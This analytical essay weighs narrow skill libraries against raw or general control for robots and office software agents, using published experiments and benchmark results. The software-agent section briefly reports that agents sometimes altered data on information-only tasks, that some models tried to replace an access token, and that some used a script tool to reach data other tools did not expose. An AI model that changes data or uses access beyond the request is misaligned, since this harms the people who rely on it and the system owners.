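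In an open kitchen, the robot could move half a metre sideways in three motions, by turning 90 degrees, rolling half a metre and turning back. It needs the slower method of repeated small rolls and turns only when there is too little room for the full turn, and that method gets slower as space gets tighter. Each round shifts the robot sideways by roughly the roll distance times the angle in radians, so halving both quarters the shift. Moving the same half metre then takes 200 rounds and 20 metres of rolling.

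The Chow–Rashevskii theorem, from the late 1930s, gives conditions under which a few motions are enough to move a system between any two positions that a continuous path connects. It applies if the system can run each motion in reverse and if, at every point, the available directions include every direction once those created by back-and-forth sequences of the motions are added. A finite library therefore need not leave any position out of reach, however many positions there are.

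The conditions exclude much housework because some actions, such as breaking an egg, cannot be reversed the way a roll of the robot's cart can. The theorem also concerns positions, so it does not cover the stuck jar, which is a problem of force. It does not limit the length of the sequence or help the policy find it.

### Why tests of single primitives do not carry over

Each of the seventy single-joint moves is easy to test, but by combining them the robot can reach every posture to within the chosen accuracy, including those that put a hand in the gas flame or an elbow through the window. If the primitives can be combined into anything, the high-level policy has almost as much freedom as it would with raw control, and a reviewer can learn very little from the short list of primitives about what the robot will do.

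At the other extreme, a designer could require every primitive to finish with the arms folded and the hands empty. Each call would then begin with the robot in the state the engineers tested, although the kitchen around it might have changed. But the robot could no longer open even an ordinary jar, because "turn" needs the hold that "grasp" leaves behind. Primitives combine because one can start from the state in which another ended, and the engineers may not have tested that state.

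Dietterich gives an example of two subtasks that each work as defined but fail together. He returns to the maze but lets the robot also move west. The left-room subtask still ends when the robot leaves the room. The right-room subtask now ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which he calls "a very natural definition". But from all but a few cells near the goal, the quickest way to finish the right-room subtask is to go back through a door, so the robot shuttles between the rooms forever. Counting only the goal as success in the right room fixes this, though Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex settings.

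Engineers can directly test only short combinations. They could review all 25 ordered pairs of kitchen primitives, but not all 9.8 million sequences of ten, each with its own settings. Reviewing pairs is enough if every primitive has a tested set of starting states and any primitive allowed to precede it is certain to end in that set. Majumdar and Tedrake's funnels meet this condition, so their guarantee covers whole chains. If a primitive is interrupted, the guarantee no longer holds unless engineers have also checked the states in which it might stop early.

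### Limits that survive combination

Some properties don't require checking pairs of primitives. If no primitive exerts more than 20 newtons, no sequence of them does either, because the peak force of a sequence is the highest peak among its calls. More generally, if every primitive that starts in a safe state stays in safe states until it ends, then by induction every sequence that starts in a safe state stays safe. The designer can then allow any combination of primitives, including ones nobody has thought of, and still guarantee safety.

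Quantities that add up behave differently. A push that moves a jar five centimetres is harmless in the middle of a counter, but ten such pushes move it half a metre, over the edge. Forces from primitives that run at the same time can also add up. If the kitchen robot pushes a door with both hands, each within a 20-newton limit, the door can receive up to 40 newtons. Limits on such quantities have to apply to a running total or to the whole robot, so the system needs a component that tracks them across calls.

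A designer can also write a prohibition into the instruction. Skill Machines, a later extension of the Boolean method that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested, accepts instructions such as "deliver coffee while avoiding the decorations". But an agent that relies on learned value estimates to follow the rule may break it where those estimates are wrong. A hard limit on force, which can be built into the primitives or a filter on commands, does not depend on what the policy has learned.

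Suppose the designer replaces "push" with a general primitive that moves the hand along any path with at most 20 newtons. The robot gains much more freedom, and the designer can tell in advance from the force limit which tasks will remain out of reach. Threading a needle takes little force, so the limit doesn't prevent it. But the stuck lid takes far more than 20 newtons. If it is eight centimetres wide, a twist of five newton-metres requires about 63 newtons on each side.

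But with the jar in a clamp and a wrench with a 25-centimetre handle on the lid, 20 newtons at the end of the handle produce the full five newton-metres, so the robot can open the jar without exceeding its limit. It could also shear off a tap with the same wrench, or push a knife through a hand with far less than 20 newtons. Limiting the hand's force does not limit the damage that force can do through a tool, so the guarantee is less useful when the robot handles knives than when it handles towels.

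## Robot experiments that vary how much low-level control is allowed

In the options framework, an agent that keeps every one-step action can always do at least as well as one that has only skills. This is true of the best possible policy, which a real agent may not find. Several groups have therefore given robots the same tasks with different levels of control and counted the successes. Their results help show whether a failure comes from a skill missing from the library or from a policy that cannot use the actions it has.

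### Two libraries with a raw action

Two groups published similar robot libraries in 2021, and both added a raw action because they expected that their ready-made motions would not be enough. Nasiriany and colleagues gave a simulated arm four ready-made primitives (reach, grasp, push and release), each lasting at most 20 small steps. A fifth, "atomic" primitive performed a single step. The arm learned eight tasks by trial and error, including stacking, opening a door and inserting a peg into a block.

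| What the policy could call | Average success over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Ready-made primitives and the raw action | 90% |
| Ready-made primitives only | 79% |
| Raw action only | 19% |

Peg insertion accounts for most of the 11-point gap between the first two rows. Without the raw action, the robot failed at that task but did about as well as the full system on most of the others. Complete failure at one task in eight would lower the average by up to 12.5 points. In the full system's successful runs, the robot picked up the peg with "grasp", lined it up with "reach" and switched to single steps only to push it in, when the peg touched the sides of the hole and the hand had to adjust.

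The robot did far worse with the raw action alone than with the library alone. Limited to single steps, it rarely got past the first stage of a task. The comparison somewhat favours the library, however, because Nasiriany and colleagues added a reward for aiming "reach", "grasp" and "push" near relevant objects, which the robot with only the raw action did not receive. When they removed this reward from the full system, it failed at picking up and placing an object.

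They also removed "grasp" from the library but kept the raw action. A grasp takes at most 20 small steps, so the robot could in principle have rebuilt it from raw actions, but it never learned to and failed the pick-and-place task. The same happened when they removed "reach". They concluded that raw actions can fill small gaps, such as the last phase of an insertion, but not "large gaps" that need many steps in a row.

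Dalal and colleagues included their "dummy" primitive for the same reason, but it gives coarser control because the policy can choose again only when a call ends. A hand tracing a circle with it draws a polygon with one side per call. With a radius of 10 centimetres and 12 calls, the polygon deviates from the circle by up to about 3 millimetres. If each call runs for 100 small steps, the drawing takes 1,200 steps.

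A 3-millimetre error does not matter when a robot wipes a table, but it could stop the robot from inserting a peg. The library still performed well on Dalal and colleagues' 16 simulated tasks, and they had a good reason to accept this imprecision. Their robots received a reward only when they finished a task, and random joint motions will rarely, if ever, bring a hand into contact with an object, so a robot exploring that way has almost nothing to learn from.

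### Language models with narrow and general primitives

Both of these systems learned from scratch. A language model already knows something about objects and a great deal about programming, so it might make better use of a lower layer. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested this with 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to handing an object from one arm to another. The model wrote a Python program, and the program called primitives for seeing and moving. Each condition had 100 trials per task. In four of the conditions the model had a single attempt:

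| Primitives | Object positions | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| High-level | Estimated from camera images | No |
| Low-level | Estimated from camera images | Yes |
| Low-level | Estimated from camera images | No |

Average success fell with each row down the table. Only the step from the second row to the third changes the level of the primitives; the other steps change what the robot can see or what help the model gets. The step to the third row also adds examples, which should have made the low-level condition easier, so the drop probably understates the value of the high-level primitives. Crashed programs account for only part of the drop.

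The low-level primitives were still well above raw control. They included functions that find an object in an image from a text description and functions that calculate which joint angles bring the hand to a given point. The programs called these functions and motion planners instead of sending commands directly to the joints. The experiment therefore compares narrow primitives with general ones.

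The general primitives were sufficient for the tasks. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions and reached an average success rate of 88.5%. They could debug over many rounds, whereas the models had one attempt, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and models. But it does show that missing primitives were not the main reason the models failed with low-level primitives.

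Fu and colleagues also argue that high-level primitives limit what a program can express. One of their examples is a program that tries a second way of finding an object if the first fails, which isn't possible when a high-level primitive has its own fixed way of finding objects. On these seven tasks, the primitives' ease of use outweighed this limit, since the models' average success was highest with them. More tasks like the stuck jar might have reversed that result.

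In other conditions, the model could see the result of its program and write another without a scene reset. Text output and error messages from the first program improved success for most models. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone. The best feedback came from a separate vision-language model that wrote a description of what had changed in the scene. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level primitives as with high-level ones, and better than it had with high-level primitives and a single attempt.

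That last result is the strongest evidence in the study that a capable model can do without narrow primitives, though Fu and colleagues show it for only one model. It also depends on the robot being able to try again after a failure, which is possible when it knocks over a cube but doesn't help once it has cracked a jar. Fu and colleagues then built a stronger agent, CaP-Agent0, which also used a library of functions taken from earlier successful programs and combined several candidate programs at each turn. It matched or exceeded the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

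Training can also close part of the gap without changing the library. Fu and colleagues trained a small coding model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, by rewarding it when its programs succeeded. Its success rate rose from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube, from 4% to 44% at stacking cubes and from 30% to 93% at wiping a spill. On a real arm, with 25 trials per task, it rose from 24% to 84% at lifting and from 12% to 76% at stacking. Anyone judging the library by the untrained model's logs would have thought it almost useless for stacking.

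### Raw control without the right training

A VLA sends motion commands at every step, so no library restricts it, but it still depends on its training. Fu and colleagues compared three VLAs with CaP-Agent0 on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a slightly altered version of a standard set of simulated household tasks. Some changes swap the positions of two objects, and others alter the instruction, for example from putting a coffee pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there.

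Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed every changed task. The third, π0.5, averaged 17% to 38% on the three groups of tasks when objects had swapped places, but only 0% to 1% when the instruction had changed. CaP-Agent0 averaged 12% to 26% with swapped objects and 14% to 18% with changed instructions. Its scores were also poor, but they barely depended on which change it faced. A robot arm can move a frying pan as easily as a coffee pot, so the VLAs didn't fail because the new tasks were physically harder. They failed because they had learned what to do in a particular scene and kept doing it.

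Engineers who replace a library with a VLA still have to prepare for each rare task, by supplying demonstrations instead of code. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a deliberately hard list of humanoid tasks describes the usual method. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The method has been more powerful than he expected. Robots at Physical Intelligence learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, although he had thought both tasks would need force sensors. But hundreds of demonstrations are a lot to collect for a task that an owner requests once a year.

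### A language model moving the arm itself

A general-purpose language model does not need demonstrations of each task, so it is a more natural candidate for a fallback that uses raw control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July, gave models from several companies different levels of control over the same robots. One robot was a simulated arm in a kitchen, with 40 tasks such as putting a plate on the stove.

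With direct control, the model issued seven numbers at a time to move and turn the hand and work the gripper. After each movement it received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the coordinates of objects. Each model had 200 trials, five for each task. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview achieving the highest (11 successful trials). The newer models often moved the hand to the right object, and some grasped it, but almost all attempts failed before the task was complete.

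Berman and colleagues made a small change to what the models could see by giving them a cursor to move over the image from the hand's camera, which reported the object and distance at that point. On a subset of ten tasks, with 50 trials, Mythos Preview's success rose from 6% to 32%. The available commands were the same, so much of the model's apparent inability to use raw control came from not being able to tell where things were.

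Later work supports the same conclusion. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes a system that lets a model query depth, distances and possible grasps and then choose among generic motions. On LIBERO-PRO, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 77.8% with these tools, while GPT-6 Astra, given only colour images, reached 61.1%. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test in which researchers stopped telling GPT-6 Astra how far each motion had missed its target. Its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. A designer whose robot fails at rare tasks may therefore gain more from adding a tool that measures the scene, which cannot break anything, than from adding a lower layer of control.

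Legged robots are harder because they fall over while the model generates its next command. Keeping one upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the models that Berman and colleagues tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up.

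A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that sends torques to the joints while the model waits. This is still raw control, with the model's decisions fixed in advance in code. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted, but none wrote one that got a humanoid up from the floor.

When Berman and colleagues instead supplied a trained walking controller, which takes a speed and a direction, the models could complete simple navigation tasks. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 over eleven tasks, including mazes and searches. The controller handled balance, but the model still had to decide where to go, and those decisions could go badly wrong. In trials with a real four-legged robot, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. Opus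 4.6 judged that a bin was out of the way, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In both cases, every command may have been within the controller's normal range.

### Letting a language model override a VLA

Berman and colleagues also tested a mixed design for the arm. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each small motion, and a language model could accept it, adjust it or replace it with its own. This let the language model use raw control whenever it judged that the VLA was about to fail.

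On the 40 familiar tasks, every language model did far better than under direct control, but substantially worse than MolmoAct did without supervision. The models overrode good proposals. Mythos Preview, the best at moving the arm itself, lost more performance than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it chose its own actions when accepting the proposal would have worked.

The researchers then made three new tasks from scenes familiar to MolmoAct. MolmoAct completed none on its own. Pairing it with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 as supervisor brought some success, and Mythos Preview solved what the researchers call "a significant portion". Each model had only 36 trials, 12 for each task. With so few, a measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 8%. Three tasks is also a very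 small sample. The result shows that a raw-control fallback can complete a task that a trained policy cannot, but it is uncertain how often this would happen.

Whether such a fallback is worth having depends on how common the new tasks are. Suppose a VLA completes 80% of familiar tasks and none of the new ones, and that supervision changes these figures to 70% and 25%. If one request in ten is new, the VLA alone completes 72% of all requests and the supervised version 65.5%. Supervision comes out ahead only if more than about 29% of requests are new. The general condition is that

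share of new tasks × gain on new tasks > share of familiar tasks × loss on familiar tasks.

A designer can strengthen the case for raw control without waiting for harder requests by reducing the loss it causes on familiar tasks. That loss would be small if the language model intervened only after the vision-language-action model (VLA) had clearly stalled. This requires the language model to recognise failure. The oldest Claude models accepted proposals from MolmoAct, the VLA, about as often on the new tasks, where the proposals were bad, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted them much less often on the new tasks, although they frequently could not find a better motion themselves.

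### The models of autumn 2026

The models in the July study were out of date by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. This is a fair example of a rare task, since no sensible library for a household robot would contain a primitive for it. However, it is a single demonstration, and poor attempts wasted only paper.

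Measured results also improved quickly. In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model was the first AI on this benchmark to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts to unfold the T-shirt.

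In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test on a simulated Unitree G1, the type of humanoid that no model in the July study could get to stand up. Each model attempted ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Each model controlled the robot by writing and running software inside a coding agent. Artificial Analysis describes the agents as "directly controlling a humanoid", which rules out a short menu of household skills but leaves unclear whether the programs had to set each of the 29 joints or could send a walking speed to a ready-made controller. All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Since July's models could not control a humanoid at all without a trained policy, this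 uniform success would be easier to explain if the walking controller was supplied. In that case, the 61% measures performance with general primitives and code, and is not directly comparable to the 5.5% for direct control of an arm.

Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These tasks and the walking task account for 40 of its 61 successes. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Loading dishes and laundry are among the most ordinary requests a household robot would get, so access to a lower layer did not make the models reliable at common tasks, let alone rare ones.

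Each model also had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a model learns a task, but it is too generous for testing a fallback for something like a wedged drawer, which should be opened on the first attempt.

Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that such models may mainly affect how quickly robots acquire new abilities. A manufacturer would need only a software update that gives a language model access to the robot's sensors and motors, with no new hardware or robot-specific training. This makes raw control very easy to add, which increases the pressure to add it to fixed primitive libraries even where performance is mediocre. Isola also notes that such a connection could be open to hackers, and that in September these robots were still far less capable than ones with dedicated software.

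By late November that gap had closed on at least one ranking. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot software evaluation company Playground, ranked two language models above every dedicated robot model in its index. Across five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the best system of November 2026 succeeded at least four times out of five on 43% of tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. In RoboColiseum, the simulated test that 新智元 described, four language models had trailed a dedicated policy earlier that autumn at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

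### What a rare task costs under each approach

Playground also reports that the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees, so a single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs roughly $12.

As a rough estimate, if the assumed week of engineering for a narrow primitive costs $4,000, the primitive pays for itself once it has replaced about 35 completed tasks. A kind of task that makes up 0.05% of requests occurs 35 times in 70,000 requests. A household that makes 20 requests a day would take almost ten years to make that many, but a manufacturer with a thousand robots, each receiving 20 requests a day, would reach the total in three and a half days.

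If many households share a library and run into the same rare tasks, then one household's rare tasks are a much weaker reason for raw control than they seem. The case for raw control is strongest for tasks that are rare across the whole fleet. Cheaper models would change how rare a task must be to justify raw control. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks at $12 each. The primitive would then have to replace about 330 tasks to pay for itself. At the slower pace of the last two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks.

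These calculations leave out damage. At a success rate of one in ten, the robot would fail nine times for each success on average, and a few broken jars would soon cost more than the model fees. A narrow primitive that starts only when its conditions hold may therefore be worth building long before the 35th task.

### What short task lists can reveal about a long tail

These experiments isolate causes well. Nasiriany and colleagues kept the tasks identical and changed only what the policy could call, so the peg insertion result clearly shows that a plausible library can lack something a raw action supplies. The experiments cannot show how often this happens in real use. The coverage gap was about one task in eight because the researchers chose eight tasks and one of them was peg insertion. If they had chosen 20 tasks and only one had needed the raw action, the same library would have appeared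 to miss 5%.

Running more trials of the same tasks does not improve an estimate of coverage. Fu and colleagues ran 700 trials in each condition, enough to measure success on their seven tasks quite precisely, but they have only seven data points on coverage. Even if seven kinds of task were drawn at random from all those that owners request, and the library could handle every one, the share of kinds outside the library could still be as high as 35%, at the 95% confidence level. A Good-Turing estimate fails here too. It puts the chance of meeting a new kind of task at zero because none appears only once in the benchmark, but the researchers chose to run each task 100 times.

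The choice of tasks can matter more than the level of control. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61% of episodes on Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid and 41% of trials on XDOF's real arms. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which has ten scenes from real jobs such as making milk tea and working as a cashier. The robots and scoring rules also differed, so the gaps between these results do not measure the effect of the tasks alone. Even so, someone could select one of the three results to support an argument for or against raw control.

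Results from simulation may also fail to hold on real robots, though this problem is often smaller than people assume. When Nasiriany and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, the policies succeeded in 93% of stacking trials and 83% of tidying trials. The small coding model that Fu and colleagues trained did better at stacking cubes on a real arm (76%) than in simulation (44%). But Nasiriany and colleagues did not test peg insertion on the real arm, and it was the one task that clearly needed the raw action. Simulators reproduce an arm's free motion more faithfully than they reproduce friction and jamming, which is where a robot is most likely to need finer control than its library offers. Failures in a simulator also have no physical consequences, which favours methods that learn by repeated attempts.

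A more informative test would draw its tasks from a log of real requests, use each task once and allow no practice. The robot would attempt every task with the library alone, with the library plus a raw action, and with the raw action alone, and the researchers would record breakages as well as successes. With 100 tasks, an estimated coverage gap of 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A person would have to replace the policy on the failed tasks, as in Smith and colleagues' pouring experiment, because otherwise a poor policy would make the library seem to cover fewer tasks than it does.

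## Software-agent experiments: narrow tool catalogues against general interfaces

Researchers can test software agents on far more tasks than they can robots, because they can restore the system to its starting state after each task. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave language models 729 office tasks on three platforms. Of these, 330 were on ServiceNow, which companies use to handle requests to their IT departments; 192 were on GitLab, which hosts software projects; and 207 were on ERPNext, which keeps accounts, stock and staff records.

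Each model attempted the tasks through three interfaces. With a tool catalogue, it could call only ready-made tools. With a web browser, it clicked and typed as a person would, which is close to raw control. With a terminal, it could run any command, but mostly sent requests to the platform's API (application programming interface), the set of operations the platform offers to other programs. Such a request is a general primitive because the agent can use it to call any of these operations with any content.

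The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each comparison kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the interface. After each attempt, a program checked the platform for the requested result.

### An iPad order through three interfaces

One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company's list of equipment. The agent with the tool catalogue found the iPad but couldn't order it, because none of its 83 tools could place an order. It created a support ticket instead and failed the task. In a real office the ticket might have worked, because somebody in the IT department could have ordered the iPad. The success rates therefore measure what an agent can do without a person's help.

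The browser agent reached the right page but mishandled its nested frames and failed after a long and costly attempt. The terminal agent got the quotation marks in its request wrong and sent requests to addresses that did not exist. The server returned an error message each time. The agent then wrote the request to a temporary file, which avoided the problem with quotation marks, and tried other addresses until one accepted the order. Its attempt cost about a tenth as much as the browser agent's.

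A tool for placing orders would have formatted the request correctly, so some of these mistakes came from using a general terminal. The agent could recover because a rejected request changes nothing, unlike a robot's failed attempt to open a jar.

### Success with 83, 81 and seven tools

| | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All 729 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in the catalogue | 83 | 81 | 7 | |
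| Success with the catalogue | 11.5–18.5% | 45–49% | 56–69% | 33–39% |
| Success with the browser | 62–78% | 81–85% | 62–82% | 69–80% |
| Success with the terminal | 74–79% | 71–80% | 68–77% | 73–79% |

Each range runs from the worst of the four models to the best. The number of tools is a poor guide to success. The ServiceNow and GitLab catalogues are almost the same size, but the agents did about three times as well on GitLab. Agents using tools came closest to matching the results from the other interfaces on ERPNext, which has a few general tools. "Create document", for example, works for an invoice, an employee or a project. But the platforms also have different tasks, so this comparison alone cannot show that general tools caused the better result.

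A stronger model did not help much when it had to use the catalogues. Bechard and colleagues also tested Qwen-3.6-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights. With the catalogues, Qwen completed 31.9% of all tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.9%. With the terminal, Qwen completed 54.5% and Sonnet 72.7%. A better model can make better use of the tools it has but cannot call one that is missing, so the models released since this study would probably gain more from a terminal than from these catalogues.

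The ServiceNow catalogue had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 tasks:

| What the task needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordering equipment | 90 |
| Working with hardware assets or problem records | 60 |
| Reading a chart on a dashboard | 40 |
| Opening a particular page | 10 |
| Acting as another user | 10 |

GitLab's catalogue lacked tools for actions such as following a user or adding a member to a project. ERPNext's had no tool for deleting anything, which ruled out ten tasks. In total, 285 of the 729 tasks (39%) were of kinds that Bechard and colleagues judged infeasible with the catalogues. ServiceNow's catalogue may cover slightly more tasks than this count implies, because the agents completed about 12% of the dashboard tasks without a tool for reading charts.

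Few of these tasks are rare. Ordering a laptop is one of the most common requests an employee might make to an IT department, yet the catalogue had no tool for it and had 15 for managing software projects. The gap therefore comes mainly from a poor match between the catalogue and the tasks, and is weak evidence about rare tasks. Its size also depends on how the benchmark groups requests. Nine of the 33 kinds of ServiceNow task are orders for different items. If all orders counted as one kind, the share of ServiceNow tasks without a suitable tool would fall from 64% to 52%.

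### Tools that expose too few fields

To remove the effect of missing tools, Bechard and colleagues looked at the 444 tasks that all three interfaces could in principle handle. Success rose to between 52% and 60% with the catalogues, compared with 73% to 79% with the terminal. This gap was about half as large as on the full set of tasks.

They attribute the rest to tools that exposed too few fields. A tool for creating an incident report may accept only a handful of fields, while the underlying API accepts dozens. If a task requires a field that the tool leaves out, the agent cannot fill it in.

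On the ServiceNow form-filling tasks, models using the catalogue almost always failed, even when it had a tool for creating the record they needed. The tasks covered five kinds of record, and the catalogue had creation tools for three of them (incidents, change requests and users). Four models each attempted ten tasks of each kind, so 120 of the 200 attempts had a matching creation tool. The models completed only 2% of the 200, which means at most four of those 120 succeeded. With the terminal, they completed 89% of the form-filling attempts.

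Much of this second gap is therefore also a coverage gap, although it would not be visible in a list of tool names. Estimating coverage by matching tools to tasks, as Stein did, counts some tasks as covered even though the matching tool cannot complete them. Similarly, the kitchen robot has a "turn" primitive but cannot open the stuck jar with it.

### One tool that sends any request

Unlike a catalogue, the terminal lets the agent send any request, store files, write scripts and process data. To separate the first of these abilities from the rest, Bechard and colleagues gave two models a single tool that sends one request to the platform's API. The agent chose the operation, the address and the content, and the tool added the login details. The agent had no terminal and no files.

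| Success and average cost per task | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogues | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| One request tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| Terminal | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| Browser | 72.2%, $3.29 | 79.9%, $3.97 |

Replacing the whole catalogue with one general primitive raised success by 40 points for both models. With 729 tasks, chance would typically shift each success rate by less than two points, which is too little to explain the increase. The terminal's other features added no measurable benefit on these tasks.

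This is the clearest experimental support so far for step 5 of the argument from rare tasks to raw control, which holds that the cheapest repair is often one general primitive. The repair worked for both common and uncommon tasks, and it cut running costs by at least half. It did not extend to raw control, since the agent did not need a mouse or keyboard.

Most of the tasks needed only a handful of requests, which favoured the request tool. To change a field in 50 records, an agent must make 50 separate calls with that tool, whereas in a terminal it can write one short loop. The tasks also rarely needed files, which are useful when a response is too long for the model to read in full.

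A general primitive also gives an agent more ways to change something by mistake. Bechard and colleagues checked every request that altered data and counted how often agents made one on tasks that asked only for information. The terminal agents did so in nine of 465 attempts and the catalogue agents in two of 466. On one GitLab task, which asked for an access token for a news feed, three of the four models tried to replace the token. The numbers are too small for a precise comparison, and the same check was impossible for the browser because a click that submits a form looks like any other click.

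The catalogue was less narrow than it appeared. One of its 83 tools creates a "script include", a piece of code that runs on the ServiceNow server. On 12 tasks, catalogue agents used this tool to reach data that no other tool exposed. To know what a library permits, a reviewer has to find its most general entry, which may have an unremarkable name.

### Whether the gap is structural

Bechard and colleagues accept that more tools and more fields would narrow the gap, but write that "the constraint remains structural" because, they argue, every narrow tool is a rigid interface to an API that a terminal agent can use directly. This is weaker than claiming that no finite number of added narrow primitives would close the gap. Their experiment cannot establish the stronger claim because they used publicly available catalogues without extending them, to test what a company would get off the shelf.

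Some of the missing tools would have been easy to add. GitLab's catalogue already has tools for project milestones, but they are off by default. ServiceNow's catalogue includes a file listing 93 tools, 11 of which do not work because nobody has written their code. ServiceNow's API can also place an order in one call, given an item, a quantity and the chosen options. Turning that operation into a single narrow tool would reduce the number of ServiceNow tasks without a suitable tool from 210 to 120.

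An API is a finite list of operations, so a catalogue with a tool for every operation, including every field, could do whatever the general request tool can. The difference is the effort needed to build it. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted 988 operations in GitLab's API, more than ten times the number of tools in the catalogue that Bechard and colleagues tested. At a week per tool, one engineer would need 19 years to build them all, although software can now generate such tools from an API's description. A thousand tools would also take up a lot of room in the model's prompt, or require a search step to find the right one.

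If each customer could define new kinds of record, the list would no longer be finite. No set of tools built for named kinds of record could cover them all, but ERPNext's "create document" could, because it takes the kind of record as a parameter. In that case, making the primitives slightly more general can help more than adding many new ones.

Song and colleagues directly measured the effect of enlarging a library. Their agent sent requests to the APIs of several test websites, including a simple copy of the discussion site Reddit. That site offered only 18 operations, none of them for voting on a post. The researchers added 13 more, modelled on the real Reddit and chosen without looking at the test tasks. The agent's success rate on the site's tasks rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

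Doubling the success rate with 13 additions to the API is strong evidence that part of the gap came from neglect. But the agent still failed at four tasks in five. A version that could also use the browser reached 51.9% on the same site, so many of the remaining failures were on tasks that the API could not complete or made harder. Results from before and after a single extension are too few to show whether further additions would close the gap or bring diminishing gains.

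### What general interfaces miss

A general request tool can do only what the service's API allows. Song and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and judged half of them unsolvable through the API alone. In one, the agent had to delete all negative reviews of a product in an online shop, but the API had no operation for reading or deleting reviews. An agent with both interfaces solved it by finding the product through the API and removing the reviews in the browser.

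On the whole benchmark, the agents succeeded at 14.8% of tasks with the browser, 29.2% with the APIs and 38.9% with both. These success rates are of historical interest, because they come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The finding that half of the tasks could not be done through the API is more durable, because it depends on the websites and would stay the same with a better model.

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account of this difference. An API agent cannot use a feature that developers left out of the API, while an agent with a mouse and keyboard can operate anything visible on the screen, though less reliably. On this account, the browser should have much wider coverage. On ServiceNow in 2026, however, each general interface seemed to have gaps. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent missed, and the browser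 agent solved 51 that the terminal agent missed. Choosing the right agent for every task would have raised the success rate to 89.1%, more than 15 percentage points above either agent alone.

Most of these 106 differences probably reflect unreliable agents rather than missing abilities. The benchmark has ten versions of each of its 33 kinds of ServiceNow task, and completing even one shows that the interface can handle that kind. Sonnet 4.6 completed at least one version of all 33 kinds with the browser, 32 with the terminal and only 14 with the tool catalogue. But with the terminal, it completed all ten versions of only three kinds.

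Impersonation, in which an administrator acts as another user, was the only kind of task the terminal agent never completed, whereas the browser agent needed two clicks. The terminal agent found what seemed to be the right address and received a reply that signalled success, but nothing changed, because ServiceNow tracks impersonation through browser cookies. An agent could in principle do the task from the terminal by copying the cookies and sending them along, but none of the agents discovered this.

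Bechard and colleagues found only one clear case that the terminal cannot handle. ServiceNow has a drag-and-drop editor for building automated workflows, and ServiceNow's public API offers no equivalent. None of the benchmark's tasks required this editor, so the terminal's near-complete coverage partly reflects the choice of tasks.

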